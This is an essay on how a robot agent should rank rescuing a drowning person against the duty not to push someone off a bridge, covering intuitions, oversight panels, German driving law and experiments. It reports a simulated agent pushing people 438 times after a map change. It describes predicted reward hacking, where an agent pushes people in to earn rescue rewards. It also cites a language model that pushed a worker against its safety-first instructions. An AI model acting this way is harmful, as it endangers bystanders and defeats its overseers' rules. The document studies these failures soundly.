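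Nobody has much experience writing one rule for thousands of robots. A bystander's recoil from a single push may therefore be good evidence about that push but poor evidence about a policy. The same may be true of the moral judge's feeling that the rescue should come first, which the agent immediately turns into a policy.

### A remote operator tilts the bridge

We could test how much bodily force matters with a case in which the rescuer pushes no one. A woman in a control room presses a button that tilts the bridge, and the person standing on it slides into the river. She then levels the bridge, and a rescuer runs across. If people object to the push only because of the bodily force, they should object much less to this case.

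The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. The operator tilts the bridge to get rid of the person, so we should compare her with a rescuer who deliberately shoves them, not with one who merely runs into them. We should compare the rescuer who runs into someone with a different operator, such as one who swings the bridge round to meet a rescuer, knowing that the jolt may throw someone off.

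| | With the rescuer's body | By remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the person clears the way | The rescuer shoves them off | The operator tilts the bridge to tip them off |
| The fall is a side effect | The rescuer runs into them | The operator swings the bridge round and the jolt throws them off |

The rescuer should be human in all four cases, to avoid the question of whether a robot's motors count as muscles. The chance of a fall, the danger in the water and the length of the delay should also be the same in each.

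Based on the earlier experiments, we would expect the shove to get the lowest rating and the two side-effect cases to get about equal ratings. The trap-door results suggest that the tilt would still bother many people, since replacing a push with a trap door only cut disapproval from 69% to 37%. Some of the 37% who still disapproved may have objected to using the man's body to stop the trolley, which doesn't happen in the drowning cases.

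Suppose people object when a rescuer pushes someone off the bridge, but not at all when an operator tilts the bridge by pressing a button. Since the difference between the two acts doesn't matter morally, at least one of these reactions must be wrong, but the experiment can't show which. People may be too hard on the rescuer, as Greene would say. Or they may be too easy on the operator because pressing a button doesn't feel like attacking anyone, even though the victim drowns either way. We need some other reason to decide which reaction to correct. The number of lives doesn't provide one, because one person dies whether or not the agent acts.

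If people object to the tilt almost as much as to the shove, force can't be the main explanation. A plausible alternative is that they object to endangering someone who would otherwise have been safe, which both the rescuer and the operator do.

We can check this by changing only whether the person on the bridge is safe. In the new case, the bridge is about to collapse, so the person will fall into the same water a minute later anyway. If people now accept the tilt much more readily, their reaction probably does depend on the person's safety. If they still object, they may dislike the idea of anyone deciding who falls.

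Foot and Thomson would say that a reaction to endangering someone who was safe responds to exactly the right thing. A consequentialist would disagree, and no survey will settle that dispute. But the second premise of the debunking argument would no longer have nearly everyone's agreement, because people accept that using muscle makes no moral difference far more readily than they accept that it makes none who was in danger to begin with. Berker's doubt about what psychologists would find seems justified here.

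### Philosophers and the order of cases

If ordinary reactions are unreliable, perhaps we should rely on people who have thought about such cases for years. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by giving professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders, including one about pushing someone and one about flipping a switch.

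People who read about the push first were more likely to give both cases the same rating. Philosophers, including specialists in ethics, were at least as susceptible to this order effect as everyone else. The order even influenced whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, a general principle that one might expect them to have settled views about. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the effects persisted when they encouraged philosophers to reflect before answering.

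The order in which someone reads two stories is plainly irrelevant to whether either act is wrong. Evidence that order affects people's judgements is therefore a reason to distrust those judgements that requires no controversial moral premise. It raises a difficulty for the method of cases, which takes readers through long series of examples, each of which may affect how they judge the next. It also counts against consequentialist and deontological experts alike, because it concerns how stable their judgements are, whichever theory they favour.

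The order of episodes could matter a great deal for Dargasz's agent, because a single correction can establish a ranking. A judge who had just watched several drownings might be quicker to demand a rescue than one who had just watched several pushes. Designers could reduce this risk by varying the order in which different judges see the same episodes and teaching the agent only what the judges agree on.

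An order effect doesn't make every intuition worthless. Reading the cases in reverse order would not lead anyone to approve of pushing a person off a bridge to deliver a parcel.

### Checking a surprising verdict

When the agent reaches a verdict that most people reject, its designers could work through four steps.

1. Check the facts. People may be imagining a robot that can't pull anyone out of the water, or a bridge that would have cleared in a second. If they change their minds when they learn the actual odds, there was never a moral disagreement. If the robot had time to wait, the mistake was the robot's.
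2. Vary one feature at a time. Replace the shove with a tilting bridge, give the person on the bridge a lower chance of falling, put five people in the water, and change the order in which people read the cases. The aim is to find out which features the reaction depends on, and then to ask whether those features matter.
3. Try the ranking in other cases. Suppose a care robot hears somebody choking upstairs, and a man with a walking frame is in its way on the staircase. A rule that rescue always outranks not pushing tells the robot to knock him down the stairs, even if he could step onto the landing in two seconds. The opposite rule has problems too, because a paramedic who may never risk knocking anyone over can't push through a crowd to reach someone whose heart has stopped.
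4. Revise the rule or the intuition, whichever has less support after the first three steps.

In the bridge case, both the fixed ranking and the feeling that the robot must never touch anyone on a bridge would probably need revising. The ranking handles the staircase case badly and would have the robot push people even when this saves nobody, so the designers should limit it to cases where waiting is likely to be fatal and the person pushed is unlikely to come to serious harm. The feeling is too broad as well, since most people who have it would forgive the paramedic.

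The procedure also suggests that an intuition can overturn a ranking based on one judge's remark if the intuition stays the same when people know the facts and read the cases in any order, and if it depends on something we are prepared to defend, such as the safety of the person on the bridge. An intuition that fades when the agent presses a button instead of pushing shouldn't overturn much. For intuitions between these two, the designers may have to admit that they don't know how much weight to give them.

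These steps amount to a search for what Greene calls "double-wide reflective equilibrium", which is wide reflective equilibrium that includes scientific knowledge about our own judgements. Berker mentions a similar reply to Singer by the philosopher Folke Tersman, who says that people seeking a wide equilibrium can take into account evidence that some intuitions are unreliable. So Singer's evidence may be a reason to use the method more carefully rather than abandon it.

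### Who should be the moral judge

Someone still has to carry out these steps and decide what to tell the agent. Dargasz's judge is currently a program, but she hopes a person or group of people will eventually take over. She doesn't think just anyone should have the authority to shape the agent's reasoning, because they would be imposing their own moral convictions on everyone else. She also warns that if the feedback came from public opinion, the system's legitimacy might rest on popular approval alone.

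This warning confuses two things the public might contribute: evidence about whether the push is right, and the authority to decide. A quick poll provides little evidence, for the reasons above. But a town may be entitled to decide what robots do on its bridges even if it decides badly, just as it may set a speed limit that experts consider too low. Popular approval can therefore make it legitimate to adopt a rule without making the resulting pushes right.

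Dargasz points to social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences or judgements, as a basis for appointing a judge. Voting creates a problem for an agent that learns from reasons. Suppose three panel members agree that a push is justified only if waiting would probably have been fatal and the robot could pull out the person it pushed, but they disagree about the facts of one episode.

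| Panel member | Would waiting have been fatal? | Could the robot pull the person out? | Was the push justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panel member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for pushing and a majority still rejects the push. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The agent learns not to push if the panel votes on the verdict and to push if it votes on the conditions, so whoever chooses the voting method can decide what the agent does.

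Deliberation would help in this example, because Ben and Chloe disagree about questions that a lifeguard or an engineer could answer. It can also help people notice that they were imagining different cases. It won't always produce agreement, and confident speakers can dominate a discussion, but a panel that has worked through the four steps together has much better grounds for its answer than a thousand people who each spent a minute on a questionnaire.

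The panel should include the people who would bear the risk. Most residents may never use the bridge, and they could easily approve a rule under which somebody else gets pushed. Ronzoni and Valentini think we can't do without intuitions altogether, and propose to control their use by combining reflective equilibrium with a requirement that people be able to justify principles to one another. Someone who fishes from the bridge every morning would be well placed to say whether a proposed rule meets that requirement.

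Dargasz's suggestion of involving ethicists seems sensible if they advise the panel, by preparing cases and challenging its reasons, rather than have the final say. They are good at inventing test cases and spotting when a rule justifies more than it should, and they know the arguments on both sides. But they disagree with one another about this kind of case, and like other people, they judge cases differently depending on the order in which they see them.

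### The Ethical Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a person exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the Ethical Turing Test, as Dargasz describes it, human observers assess whether an artificial agent's decisions or actions are ethically adequate. She thinks this test suits her agent better than counting successful rescues, which would judge it by the consequentialist standard she wants to avoid.

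A central criticism of the test is that it judges a system only by its behaviour, so a robot that did the right thing for a terrible reason would pass. Dargasz answers that observers of her agent could also see its reasons. They could check whether it followed its rules and whether those rules capture what matters in the situation, and then correct any that don't.

Seeing an agent's rule as well as its actions is an advantage. An observer who only saw a robot run across a bridge and pull two people out of the water might be delighted. If they also saw the rule "rescue outranks not pushing", they could ask what the robot would have done if the person on the bridge couldn't swim.

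However, Dargasz says that using the test this way is essentially the same as asking a moral judge for feedback. The test therefore can't settle who should be the judge. If the panel that trained the agent also tests it, the agent will pass as long as it learned what the panel taught, even if that was wrong. An independent panel would be a better check, but its approval would still be only evidence, not proof, that the agent acts well. A clear explanation might also persuade observers even when the ranking behind it is wrong.

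The results will also depend on which episodes the observers see. Everyone survived in Dargasz's basic simulation, so observers who watched only those pushes might judge the agent by its good luck. They should see episodes that stop before the outcome is clear, including some in which a second agent waits in the same situation. They should also see pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as whether the bridge is about to clear. An agent with a fixed ranking would push in both cases, so observers who approved of one push would also have to judge the other.

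## Whether a machine should be given this permission

The duty not to push people is both a moral duty and a safety requirement of the kind that engineers impose on any robot working near people. Dargasz acknowledges that an agent that puts the rescue first gives up some of this safety for what she calls moral optimality, which means doing whatever is morally best.

She describes the two duties as conditions that should always hold: nobody drowns, and the agent never pushes anybody off the bridge. Without the robot, people could still fall in and drown, but no robot would push them. A town that lets the robot onto its bridge therefore gains a possible rescuer but also takes on a new danger.

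In the same discussion, Dargasz suggests that designers may not need to aim for moral optimality. Suppose someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the robot could deliver its parcel on the way to them by taking a slightly longer route. She thinks it presumably should, because the aim may be to build machines that behave acceptably while doing their job. By the same standard, a robot that waits on the bridge could be behaving acceptably even if pushing would be slightly better, although this is much harder to believe when waiting means that someone drowns.

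### One push and a standing rule

A lifeguard who shoves past a bystander makes one decision about people she can see, while a designer who gives a robot a ranking decides in advance for every robot that runs the software, on every bridge. We might approve of what the lifeguard did without wanting a rule requiring all lifeguards to shove people whenever someone is in the water. We can also support a rule without approving of every use of it. For example, it makes sense to let ambulances pass red lights, even though some drivers will use the permission badly.

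Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed to write guidelines for self-driving cars, relied on a similar distinction. It said a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. Courts make such judgements afterwards, when they know the circumstances, and the commission thought that nobody could readily turn them into general rules or software. It concluded that no one can program a choice between one life and another in a way that's beyond ethical question.

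However, a robot that always waits is also following a general policy, and someone may drown because of it. Designers can't avoid choosing a policy, so the commission's point doesn't show that the robot should wait. It does support a policy that requires little judgement from the machine. A robot that stops for people on a bridge only has to recognise that someone is there, while one that pushes only when a push is justified also has to recognise that someone is drowning and estimate how long they have, how likely a fall is, and whether it could pull both people out.

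### Accepting the rule before anyone is in danger

People who don't know whether they will be in the water or on the bridge might accept a rule that lets robots push, if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. The Ethics Commission considered a similar argument about cars and said that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally. The program would then have been in the interest of everyone, including the people it later sacrificed, as long as nobody knew who they would be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers the risk of infection for everyone.

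We can apply this to the earlier example with a 10% chance of drowning at each step, an even chance of a fall, and a robot that can pull out anyone it knocks in. Take someone who is equally likely to be either of the two people:

| Time until the bridge clears | Added risk of death if robots wait | Added risk of death if robots rush |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Three steps | 9.9% | 4.3% |

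This person should want robots to rush when the bridge will stay blocked for three steps and to wait when it will clear in one. The argument therefore supports a rule that depends on the length of the wait rather than a fixed ranking. It doesn't support pushes that are certain to kill, since these don't lower anyone's overall risk.

The argument also assumes that people are equally likely to end up in either position, which may be false. Someone who fishes from the bridge every morning and never swims has much more to fear from the rule than a child who plays on the riverbank. With the three-step wait, the person on the bridge takes on a 5% risk to improve the other person's chances by 16 percentage points. Anyone who is more than about three times as likely to be on the bridge as in the water is therefore worse off under the rule.

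The angler could fairly complain that the rule makes him less safe for other people's benefit. We accept some unequal risks of this kind, such as the danger speeding ambulances pose to people who live near hospitals. But the commission's condition was that everyone's risk should fall equally, and the rule doesn't meet it.

The rule would also affect people when nobody is drowning. Pedestrians can relax around a robot if they know it will always stop for them. If robots sometimes push people, a pedestrian who sees one coming can't tell whether it has detected an emergency behind them, is malfunctioning, or is about to stop. Some people would avoid narrow bridges, and others might hurt themselves jumping out of the way. Someone could also pretend to drown to make the robot knock an enemy into the river.

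### What Germany decided about cars

The Ethics Commission refused to extend the argument from vaccination to the conclusion that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It regarded any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as wrong. Its rules prohibit offsetting victims against one another, though they allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. They also forbid those who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice uninvolved people.

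The commission's members couldn't agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. Their disagreement doesn't support allowing the push, because the person on the bridge is in no danger unless the robot pushes them.

A push that is likely to kill seems plainly to break these rules. The robot creates the risk, and the person on the bridge is not involved in the emergency. The commission was also mainly concerned with crashes that a car can't avoid, whereas the robot can avoid this collision by stopping. Someone defending the push could answer that the commission was writing about traffic accidents, not rescues, and that a pedestrian is arguably involved in traffic. A push that will only soak someone is easier to reconcile with the rules, since it causes no serious injury.

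The commission preferred to prevent dilemmas from arising. Its suggestions included better brakes, signals to warn people at risk, and limits on where vehicles may operate. A town could similarly give its robots loud horns, keep them off narrow bridges when people are crossing, and put life rings on both banks.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits the commission's report with paving the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the Act requires vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If injuring people is unavoidable, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. But the law firm CMS points out in its guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, that the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit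 quantitative assessments. That makes the Act less strict than the commission, and Kirchmair writes of its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

These provisions don't settle the bridge case, because being in the water isn't a personal characteristic and there is one person on each side. Another of the Act's requirements is more relevant. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk. Driving into a pedestrian normally breaks traffic law, so a vehicle in the robot's position would presumably have to stop. (The Act covers motor vehicles, and a small delivery robot on a footbridge may fall outside it.)

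### 438 pushes with nobody to rescue

A robot with a good rule can still push people by mistake. Dargasz trained a reason-based agent on a map with two bridges, where one person stood permanently on the left bridge. The agent learned to deliver its package across the right one. She then moved the person to the right bridge. In 1,000 episodes after the change, the agent delivered every package and pushed the person into the water 438 times.

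These pushes had nothing to do with a rescue. The person on the bridge was the only one on the map, and there was nowhere for anyone to fall into the water by accident. Dargasz notes that the agent detected no conflict between its duties, but none existed, because only the duty not to push applied.

The failure was in the hazard network, which estimates the risk of a push. It had learned that the danger was on the left bridge, so it didn't rate steps onto the right bridge as risky, and the shield allowed them. Retraining the hazard network stopped the pushes, but the delivery network kept steering the agent toward the bridge that was now off limits, and the agent often wandered into the water.

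| Agent on the new map | Packages delivered | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, no retraining | 1,000 | 438 |
| Reason-based, hazard network retrained | 586 | 0 |
| Reason-based, hazard and delivery networks retrained | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-trained, no retraining | 477 | 195 |

The reward-trained agent also pushed people after the move, so this kind of failure isn't unique to reason-based agents. But the failure does show that a correct reason theory is not enough. The reason-based agent's theory correctly implied that it must not push the person on the bridge, but the network was wrong about which actions would push them.

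The moral judge couldn't have corrected this mistake either, because the agent ignores any correction that names a duty it has already recognised.

The same kind of mistake can make a rescue fail. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, another reason-based agent kept heading for the old spot. Until she trained a new rescue network, it completed the rescue in only 99 of the 396 episodes that needed one. An agent with this fault could push someone off a bridge while heading to the wrong place.

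Dargasz used small networks and trained them on a single map, and she thinks more varied training could have prepared them for such changes. We therefore can't infer from the 438 pushes how often a real robot would make this mistake. But even a low error rate could matter, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a robot meets people on bridges 10,000 times for each time one of them blocks its way to a drowning person. If it mistakes a swimmer or a floating coat for a drowning person once per 1,000 meetings, the rule will produce about ten pointless pushes for each real emergency.

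A robot that waits will sometimes let a person drown, which is also a serious mistake. But unless false alarms are very rare, most of a robot's pushes may happen when no one is drowning. Designers could therefore reasonably deny a robot this permission even if they would give it to a trained lifeguard, who is much less likely to mistake a coat for a person.

### A reward for each rescue

Dargasz also describes how an agent could learn to push people on purpose. If it received a reward for each person it rescued, it would probably learn to push people into the water to earn more rewards by pulling them out. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. To avoid it, Dargasz rewarded the agent only when nobody was left in the water. She didn't test the version with a reward for each rescue, so the pushing is a prediction,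 but reward hacking is a well-known problem.

The agent's reason theory could again be sound. It would still imply that people in the water need rescuing, and the agent would rescue them. The fault would be in what the rescue network had learned to do.

Ranking the rescue first would make this fault more dangerous. Suppose the rescue network, which decides what counts as a rescue, has learned to head for occupied squares. Its move would then conflict with the duty not to push, and because the rescue ranks higher, the shield would switch off. Anyone inspecting the agent's reasoning would find the same explanation as in a real emergency, that the rescue outranked the duty not to push.

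If the ranking were reversed, the shield would stay on and block the move. Designers who aren't sure they have chosen the rewards well therefore have a reason to rank not pushing first, even if they believe rescuing people matters more.

Dargasz suggests that the agent could instead learn its rewards from human feedback, so that its idea of a rescue would match the judge's. Another option is to derive the rewards from a formal description of each duty. This might produce more effective rescues, but perhaps by methods that people wouldn't accept.

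### What GRACE changes

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), a January 2026 design by Jahn and colleagues, divides an agent into three parts. The Moral Module determines which kinds of action are permissible, the Decision-Making Module chooses a specific action, and the Guard checks that action and can block it. The Decision-Making Module can be almost any AI system, including a language model.

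In Dargasz's agent, the rescue network takes over once the rescue has priority, and nothing checks whether its moves help anyone. The Guard is meant to do that. In the therapist example, the system decides to report that a patient may hurt themselves and proposes a number to call. The Guard can reject the call if it isn't to an emergency number. On the bridge, a Guard could reject a move that led away from the person in the water.

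GRACE also handles complaints better. When a human adviser objects to an action, the Moral Module checks whether its own list of permissible actions was wrong or the other parts let a forbidden action through, then sends the complaint to the part responsible. A complaint about the 438 pushes would therefore go to the part whose error led to them.

The Guard can still make mistakes. It has to recognise that a step will knock someone into the water, and if it relied on the same outdated estimates as Dargasz's network, it would approve the step. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings the check can only be probabilistic. The Guard also wouldn't stop an agent from pushing people in to rescue them unless someone had defined a rescue in a way that excluded this.

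The Guard also enforces the Moral Module's conclusions, whether or not they are right. If a fixed ranking made an immediate rescue the only permissible action, the Guard would approve the push and might even block an attempt to wait. Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full design. They plan to measure how reliably it keeps to its moral limits, how much it slows the agent down, and how well it takes advice from real people.

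### Language models and the order to push

A language model choosing the robot's actions might not follow a ranking that called for a push. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models written dilemmas, some with an explicit order of priorities to follow. All ten models pulled the lever in the switch case in more than 90% of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten refused more than half the time to push the man, even when their instructions required it. They refused even more often to save five people by throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs.

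Singh and colleagues think the models' safety training taught them to avoid answers that resemble harm. This tendency may not protect the person on the bridge, because one model made the opposite mistake. In a story about a fire, Command-R 7B could save four prototype robots by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Although its instructions put human safety first, it chose to push the worker, and explained that the robots could help to rescue humans in future.

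More capable models also disagree about pushing. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Madur tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with and without extra reasoning. All five approved of pulling the lever, but they split on other cases, including versions of the footbridge case. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), most models distinguished redirecting a threat from using lethal force on an unwilling person. Since the models have no bodily aversion to pushing, they probably learned this distinction from human writing.

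Extra reasoning changed the verdicts of Madur's models in only 1% to 9% of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model. It more often changed the ethical theory given as the basis for an answer, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Designers should therefore be careful about treating a model's stated reasons as the source of its decisions. Dargasz's agent has an advantage here because it derives its duties from rules that people can read.

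These trolley results don't show what a model would do about an obstructor when there is one life on each side, and a written answer may not match what a robot controlled by the model would do. Designers who wanted a robot to push only in rare cases would need to test the whole system on the bridge itself. They would have to check that it pushes when the rule requires it and holds back when the bridge is about to clear, when the fall would probably be fatal, and when the person in the water is only swimming.
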